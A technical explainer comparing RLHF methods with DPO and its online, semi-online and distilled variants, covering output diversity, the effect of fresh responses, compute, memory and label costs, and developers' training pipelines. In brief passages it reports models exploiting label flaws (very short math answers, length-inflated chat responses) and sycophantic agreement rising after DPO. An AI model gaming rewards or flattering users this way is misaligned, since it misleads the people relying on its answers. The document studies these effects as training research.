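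With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the popular response 80% of the time, matching people's preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the odds in favor of that response rise to about a million to one. A mild majority preference for one phrase or one approach to a problem can therefore almost eliminate the alternatives under either RLHF or DPO.

Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty in PPO reduced both the quality of summaries and their variety for each post, even though a stronger penalty should preserve more variety according to this formula. Real training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum, so adjusting $\beta$ may not reliably preserve variety.

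Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into a term that rewards variety, with strength $\alpha$, and one that keeps responses likely under the reference model, with strength $\beta$. The odds in the example become $4^{1/\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 1$ restores the 80% share even when $\beta$ is small. In practice, quality declined at high values of $\alpha$, and they recommend a compromise. Their method also works with a DPO-style loss. For PPO, *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty, which increased the variety of responses by 17% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 6% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

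## How much does it matter that the model trains on its own fresh responses?

Most comparisons between RLHF and DPO change both whether there is a reward model and whether the policy trains on its own new responses. When PPO beats DPO, as it narrowly did in Ivison and colleagues' experiments on broad data, either difference could be the reason. To separate the two effects, researchers keep DPO's loss but have the policy write new responses during training.

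### From offline to online DPO

Standard DPO is offline, so it trains on a fixed set of response pairs. Iterative DPO, which Xu and colleagues tried on safety and code, replaces the pairs only a few times, between long rounds of training. Online DPO uses new responses for every update. In semi-online DPO, a copy of the policy writes the responses, and the current policy replaces that copy every $s$ updates, where $s$ might be 10 or 100. Setting $s = 1$ gives online DPO, and never replacing the copy gives offline DPO.

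Offline data can come from the model being trained. Zhao and colleagues treat who wrote the responses and whether the dataset is fixed as separate questions. The formatting set is fixed, but its responses come from the developer's own model, so at the first update they are what the policy would write. They become outdated as the policy changes.

Every form except offline DPO needs something to label the new pairs. A run of 1,500 updates with 32 pairs each needs 48,000 comparisons. People are too slow for this, so a reward model, a judge model or a program does the labeling. Online DPO therefore loses the convenience of not needing a reward model. It uses the scores only to decide which response in a pair is preferred, while PPO and GRPO also use the size of the scores.

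### The same labels with fresher responses

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these forms with GRPO on a broad task and a narrow one, starting from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The broad task used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A public reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. The narrow task was mathematics. A program checked each final answer against the known one, and each pair consisted of a correct response and an incorrect one. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and Math500 is a set of mathematics problems.

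| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | – | – | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

The same reward model or checking program labelled the data in every run, including the offline ones, so having a reward model can't explain why online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on chat. Most of that gap must come from fresher responses. Switching from online DPO to GRPO made much less difference, and neither method was consistently ahead. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, GRPO led online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4 with GPT-4o as the judge, and Bhaskar and colleagues also found GRPO ahead on chat.

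The responses didn't need to be perfectly fresh. Replacing the sampling model every 10 updates worked about as well as replacing it after every update. Replacing it every 100 updates ($s = 100$) also worked about as well on mathematics, but was too unstable to use on chat.

In the mathematics comparison, the online and semi-online DPO runs also updated the reference model during training, while the offline run kept it frozen. An updated reference model lets the policy move further from its starting point, which may account for some of the 5-point gap. The chat comparison does not have this problem because all its runs kept the reference model frozen.

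The chat result may exaggerate what fresh responses would add with a larger dataset. A run of 1,500 updates passes through the 1,000 chat prompts almost 50 times, and the offline run was still learning from the starting model's responses at the end. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, ran a test closer to the chat set, with UltraFeedback prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 32.0 to 41.3 after three passes of offline DPO and to 45.4 after three rounds with new responses. Fresh responses contributed just under a third of the total gain, compared with over half in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs (three-quarters with GPT-4o as the judge). The number of prompts may not be the only reason for this difference, because responses renewed in three rounds are much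 less fresh than responses sampled at every update.

Training on fresh responses also gives a policy more chances to exploit a flaw in the labels. Early in the mathematics runs, the model's shorter answers were more likely to be correct. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model frozen, a model trained with online DPO could learn from this pattern to write extremely short answers, and accuracy fell. On chat, responses grew longer because the reward model favored long ones, so the team chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward.

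### Combining chat and mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues also used online DPO to train single models on both mathematics and chat. The rewards came from the program for mathematics and from the reward model for chat. GPT-4o judged the chat responses.

| Training data | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
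| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

With fresh responses, training on chat or mathematics still didn't carry over well to the other. Training on chat alone lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points, even though WildChat's prompts are broad, and training on mathematics alone helped chat only a little. Training on chat after mathematics erased everything the model had gained from the mathematics training, while training on mathematics after chat improved both. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts in each batch kept nearly all the mathematics gain.

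The higher chat scores in the last three rows don't prove that training on mathematics helps chat, because two of those models also had more chat data. The chat-only model trained on 1,000 chat prompts, while the model in the fifth row trained on 100,000 and the one in the last row on 50,000. The fourth row is better evidence because its model trained on the same 1,000 chat prompts as the chat-only model. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this model improved because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding questions.

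### Why fresh responses help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had earlier tested several explanations for the gap. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, and an 11-billion-parameter model as the judge in place of humans. For online training, the labels came from a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs used for offline training, so they added no information about the judge's preferences. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence.

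Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it sees many more responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training, so only the order of the data changed. This barely improved on ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, but it came close to the online result on the fourth, Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the later success of semi-online DPO.

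Offline training improved only slightly on the supervised model, even when both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, which was very good. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model, probably because the policy learns little from a comparison between two responses it would almost never write.

Kim and colleagues offer a theory of why the advantage grows during training. Each update moves the policy closer to the optimum, so its next responses cover the optimal policy better and the next comparisons are more informative. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model covers the optimal policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error that remains. The number of comparisons needed is of order

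$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ with only the starting model's responses,} \qquad C \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ with fresh ones}$$

Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many comparisons in the first case and twice as many in the second. The proof covers a simple class of policies and assumes that every new label follows the true preferences.

That assumption is doubtful when the labels come from a model fitted to the original pairs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, point out that such a model can't add information the pairs lack. They argue that iterative DPO benefits partly because an explicit preference model learns more from the pairs than DPO's implicit reward does. In their tests, the explicit model was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses.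 This agrees with the evidence that explicit rewards transfer better to new wording. But the explicit model's advantage can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also used an explicit model to label their shuffled pairs, and training on those pairs mostly still fell short.

### Getting the benefit with less sampling

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DP3O, never generates new responses. It fits a preference model to the stored pairs, then trains the policy to match both that model's probabilities and the original labels. If the preference model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of winning, matching only that probability requires an implicit reward gap of 0.4, whereas training on an ordinary label would keep widening the gap. They tested DP3O on HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and averaged the trained model's win rates against the starting model and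 the dataset's chosen responses.

| Training | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With correct labels, DP3O closed only half the gap to iterative DPO, in 42% less training time, though Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable. DP3O had a clearer advantage with noisy labels. When 45% of the labels were wrong, iterative DPO collapsed because it kept generating new pairs and labelling them with a bad preference model.

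Song and colleagues take the opposite approach in HyPO, which samples fresh responses but doesn't label them. It applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and uses the new responses only to penalize KL divergence from the reference model. Their coverage theorem rests on DPO's lack of this penalty. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 rather than 69. HyPO still did worse there than published PPO results. On general chat, where they trained only the last four layers of a Llama 3 model, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 26.0% at the start, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. So even without labels, fresh responses are of some use in keeping the model close to the reference.

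WPO (weighted preference optimization) imitates training on fresh responses by giving more weight to stored pairs that are more compatible with the current policy (*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, 2026). But because it only reweights existing pairs, it can't supply new responses.

Some developers collect the model's responses only once, before preference training. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents for online research, a targeted task where each attempt is slow and expensive. The fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and each of the two best attempts was paired with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task. About 21,000 pairs remained after filtering. This follows Tang and colleagues' advice to keep the data close to the starting model, but the pairs still become outdated as the model changes during training.

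### Do broad or targeted data need fresh responses more?

No experiment has varied the breadth of the data while keeping the model, the labels and the number of prompts the same. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, fresh responses helped much more on chat than on mathematics, but chat was measured by win rate and mathematics by accuracy, which aren't on the same scale. The mathematics runs also drew on over 250,000 problems, while the chat runs used 1,000 prompts. In Tang and colleagues' results, fresh responses helped more on summaries and helpful dialogue than on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Both pairs contain a narrow task and a broad one, so breadth doesn't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues found that fresh responses helped on Reddit summaries as well as on chat. On the summaries, offline DPO got worse after its first pass over the data, while DPO with new responses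 kept improving for five rounds.

How likely the starting model is to write a good response is a better predictor of whether fresh responses help than how narrow the task is. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this with two equally narrow tasks about response length. One rewarded the shortest possible response, which the starting model rarely wrote. The other rewarded responses close to the average length in the data, which it wrote often. Fresher responses clearly improved PPO on the first task and made almost no difference on the second. DPO on fresh responses beat both PPO and offline DPO on the first task, while all the methods were about equal on the second.

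A targeted dataset may or may not benefit much from fresh responses, therefore. If the report-writing model usually writes 450 words and the limit is 500, stored pairs should be enough. If users want 50-word summaries, or prompts combine five constraints that the model rarely meets together, fresh responses should help more. The same reasoning applies to each kind of request in the chat set.

Fresh responses won't help if the policy never writes a good one. Li and colleagues got much better results on constraints with pairs from a larger model than with the policy's own responses, and iterative DPO made Xu and colleagues' coding models worse even though it worked well for safety. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that the policy's own responses were three times as effective as stored ones for Llama 3, but only 0.4 times as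 effective for Zephyr. It proposes that a model needs diverse responses early in preference training and high-quality ones later. A developer can check whether the policy writes any good responses by sampling perhaps 16 for each of a few hundred prompts and scoring them. The policy can learn from its own samples even if good ones are rare, but if there are none, the developer first needs responses from a stronger model or from people.

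## What does each method cost, and what do developers use?

RLHF uses computing time to generate fresh responses, a step that standard DPO avoids. It also keeps more networks in memory and has more settings to tune. But both methods start from the same kind of labels, and on broad data the labels can cost far more than the computing.

### Memory

Training a network takes much more memory than running it. In a common setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes, which hold the parameter, its gradient, a high-precision copy and two running averages for the optimizer. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. The table applies these figures to a policy with 8 billion parameters and assumes the other networks are the same size.

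| Gigabytes | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Reference model (frozen) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Reward model (frozen) | – | 16 | 16 |
| Value model (trained) | – | 128 | – |
| Total | 144 | 288 | 160 |

PPO and GRPO also need memory for generating text, which the table leaves out. Most of PPO's extra memory goes to the value model. GRPO's memory use falls to 128 GB if a program supplies the rewards and the developer drops the KL penalty, because the policy is then the only network. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty when they trained the open model family described in *Olmo 3*, and found that training stayed stable. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), an earlier model in that family also no longer needed a reward model after the switch to GRPO. The reward model had presumably only provided a starting point for PPO's value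 model.

DPO can do without the reference model during training too. The reference model's log-probabilities for the stored responses never change, so a developer can compute them once and then unload the model. By the count above, this saves only a ninth of the memory, because the reference model is frozen and has no gradients or optimizer averages. Lambert says it halves peak memory. The saving gets closer to half if the developer also freezes the policy's own weights and trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

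Adapters also let reinforcement learning on a single skill use fewer computing resources. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs on a 120-billion-parameter model. Each run trained a new adapter for one kind of task, such as software engineering, following constraints or reading charts, and none used a KL penalty.

### Training time

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* has the fairest comparison, since it used both methods to train 13-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. DPO took 9 hours on a pod of Google's TPUv3 chips, of size either 128 or 256. PPO took 3 days on a pod of size 256, and training its reward model took about 10 hours more. RLHF therefore needed roughly 9 to 18 times as much computing as DPO.

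Other measurements cover only one method or use different data for each. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) timed DPO and SimPO, and *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) estimated the cost of a full GRPO run from its first 100 steps. Ettinger and colleagues give times for both DPO and a modified GRPO.

| Source | Training | Parameters | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
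|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Adversarial Regularization* | SimPO | 8 billion | 4 A100s, 3.2 hours | 13 |
| *Latent Adversarial Regularization* | DPO | 8 billion | 4 A100s, 4.3 hours | 17 |
| *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* | GRPO, 900 steps | 7 billion | 8 H200s, 19 hours | 152 |
| Ettinger and colleagues | DPO, one learning rate | 32 billion | 64 GPUs, up to 18 hours | up to 1,150 |
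| Ettinger and colleagues | Modified GRPO, final stretch | 32 billion | 224 GPUs, 21 days | 113,000 |

The GRPO run in the third row took nine times as many GPU-hours as the DPO run above it, even though it used H200s, which are much faster than the A100s used for DPO. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, their last 21 days of reinforcement learning cost about $226,000, while a DPO run with one learning rate cost at most $2,300.

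That last row is an extreme case because the model reasons at length before it answers. Its responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and 20 of the 28 machines did nothing but generate them. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose models wrote ordinary answers, needed only 8 of their 40 GPUs for generation. Software also affects training time. Ettinger and colleagues' smaller reasoning model first took 15 days of reinforcement learning, but only 6 days when they repeated the run with better infrastructure.

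PPO requires training a value model, and some developers train it for a while before they start training the policy. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), this initial training took about 0.5 GPU-hours for mathematics and 50 for agents that work in a computer terminal. All the PPO runs on a task started from the same trained value model.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's largest models took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. The PPO figure includes extra training on pretraining text, which reduced the drops in scores that PPO caused on some public language tests.

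Some targeted tasks also cost money beyond the GPUs. When the *OffSeeker* developers tried GRPO on a web-search agent, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They chose offline DPO and listed its search cost as zero, which must exclude the live searches that produced the preference pairs. Their agent and WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, each scored higher on three of six benchmarks. They estimate WebExplorer's search fees at over $2,900.

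### Labels, and using them again

DPO and RLHF with a learned reward model both need preference pairs, so neither starts with lower labeling costs. RLHF becomes cheaper when the developer wants to add prompts, because its second stage needs no labels.

A reward model can also serve several projects. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the RLHF dataset and reward-modeling method of an earlier NVIDIA model. The reward model is a 235-billion-parameter language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring and ranking them. It compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so a group of eight needs 28 comparisons. Reusing it reduces the number of new labels needed, but running it takes a lot of compute.

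Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs without a judge. For each prompt, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's responses had made their own model worse, but DPO improved it when they paired the same kind of responses with much weaker ones. So a developer whose model has stopped learning from good examples may still be able to improve it by contrasting them with worse ones. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered far more than the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses, but their starting model still had a lot to learn from the chosen responses.

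### Settings and faults

Reinforcement learning has more settings to tune than DPO. *WildTrace* (2026) lists the settings for training Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. For DPO, the main ones are the learning rate and its schedule, $\beta$, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. GRPO also needs a number of responses per prompt (8 here), a sampling temperature, a number of updates per batch of responses, and upper and lower limits for clipping. When generation and training run at the same time, the developer must also decide how outdated a response may be. In the five Nemotron runs, this limit ranged from two to eight versions of the policy.

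DPO's settings don't always carry over from one model to another either. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than those in an existing recipe for Llama 3.1. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the developers tried five DPO learning rates from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best.

Faults are easier to trace in DPO because the data is fixed, so a developer can train on one part of it and see whether the fault returns. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) did this with an Olmo 3 model that agreed with users too readily. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs made from a large and a small Qwen model, and 125,000 that a GPT model had judged. Training on the Qwen pairs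 alone, which were cheaper to label, gave a higher rate than training on the judged pairs alone.

In reinforcement learning, the policy's earlier updates affect the responses it trains on later, so removing some prompts changes all the training that follows. Problems may also come from the reward model, the value model or the generation software. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, had to correct for small differences between the probabilities that their generation and training software computed for the same tokens. They lost at least one of about five days of reinforcement learning to stability problems. Their 18 hours of DPO training also stretched over several days because the computing cluster was unreliable.

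### The two example datasets

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* used about as many pairs as the chat set has, so its times apply directly to that set. Dividing them by 12 gives rough times for the formatting set on the same hardware with a same-sized model.

| Cost | Formatting set | Chat set |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A program, almost free | 60,000 judgements |
| DPO | 45 minutes | 9 hours |
| Reward model | Not needed | 10 hours |
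| PPO | 6 hours | 3 days |

With GRPO and 16 responses per prompt, one pass over the formatting prompts would generate 80,000 responses. At the speed reported in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, about 7 responses per second on eight GPUs, this would take 25 GPU-hours, or about $50 at $2 per GPU-hour. DPO would be cheaper, but under either method the developer's time would probably cost more than the computing. Trying five learning rates would multiply the computing cost of either method by five.

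Building the formatting pairs also requires generating some responses, because DPO needs one that passes and one that fails for each prompt. If the model meets a constraint half the time, four samples will include both 88% of the time. If it meets the constraint 95% of the time, they will include both only 19% of the time, so easy constraints need more sampling.

For the chat set, the bill depends mainly on who judges the responses. Suppose a person needs three minutes for each comparison and earns $20 an hour. The labels then take 3,000 hours and cost $60,000. A pass of GRPO over the same prompts would cost about $600, plus the cost of running the reward model, so the computing that DPO saves comes to around 1% of the labelling bill. A model judge changes this. At the price Lee and colleagues paid to rewrite an instruction, 60,000 judgements would cost about $160, and GRPO would cost several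 times as much as the labels. (Judging two long responses would probably cost somewhat more than that.)

Adding 50,000 new chat prompts would favor RLHF if people do the labelling, because DPO would need another 2,500 hours of their time. RLHF would need none, as long as the reward model scores responses to the new prompts accurately.

### What developers did

Meta's use of DPO for Llama 3 is the best-known case for the method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also explored PPO, but DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. The paper gives no scores or training times for the PPO runs, so readers can't check how well Meta tuned them. The compute claim fits the measurements above, but the IFEval claim holds less well today, since Pyatkin and colleagues got higher IFEval scores from GRPO than from DPO when a program checked the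 constraints.

Meta still trained a reward model even though it chose DPO. In each of six rounds, the developers collected new human comparisons and trained a reward model on all the comparisons to date. The latest model then generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best one for supervised fine-tuning. DPO came last and mainly used the newest comparisons, because their responses came from recent models and were closer to what the policy would generate. This process was closer to iterative DPO than to the standard offline form. About 82% of the comparisons were general English, 7% were coding, and the rest were other languages, reasoning and tool use.

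The developers also had to change the DPO loss. They left out the formatting tokens that chosen and rejected responses share, because they thought these tokens were making the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. They added a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen responses, partly to keep those responses from becoming less likely.

The open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, mostly with verifiable rewards. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the DPO stage had 200,000 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code, science, safety and other subjects, and about 11% of them tested precise instruction following. The reinforcement learning stage had about 105,000 prompts, of which 29% gave constraints to follow, 29% were mathematics, 22% code and 20% chat. Programs checked the responses to the first three kinds, and a language model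 judged the chat responses. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

The scores after each stage of the 32-billion-parameter model show what each one contributed:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | 21 more days of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
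| IFEval (constraints) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |

Ettinger and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across the stages, but DPO made the model worse at following constraints. One likely reason is that no program checked whether the chosen responses met them. Reinforcement learning more than reversed that decline, but the model lost all its gains on chat. The 7-billion-parameter version also got slightly worse at following constraints after DPO, but its chat score kept rising during reinforcement learning.

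NVIDIA's recent models instead put preference training last. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, then RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps this order for its reinforcement learning and explains that training on all the verifiable tasks together helps prevent the model from getting worse at some of them. Software engineering gets a separate stage because its attempts are so slow that they would delay the other tasks. RLHF comes after both stages to improve instruction following, robustness and general conversation quality. Putting it last may also prevent the kind of loss in chat performance seen in Olmo 3, although in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, training on chat last wiped out the gains in mathematics.

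This is roughly what Lambert expected. According to Lambert, developers kept using DPO because it is simple and lets them try out new data quickly, even though reinforcement learning does slightly better. Lambert predicted that once developers had built the infrastructure to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, they would also use it to train on preferences.

NVIDIA still uses DPO. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model for text, images and video that went through a stage based on DPO before four stages of reinforcement learning. The data for the DPO stage was more targeted than Meta's. The model answered questions about images, and the developers sorted the answers by whether they were correct. They combined DPO's loss on pairs with a second loss that treats each answer on its own as good or bad.
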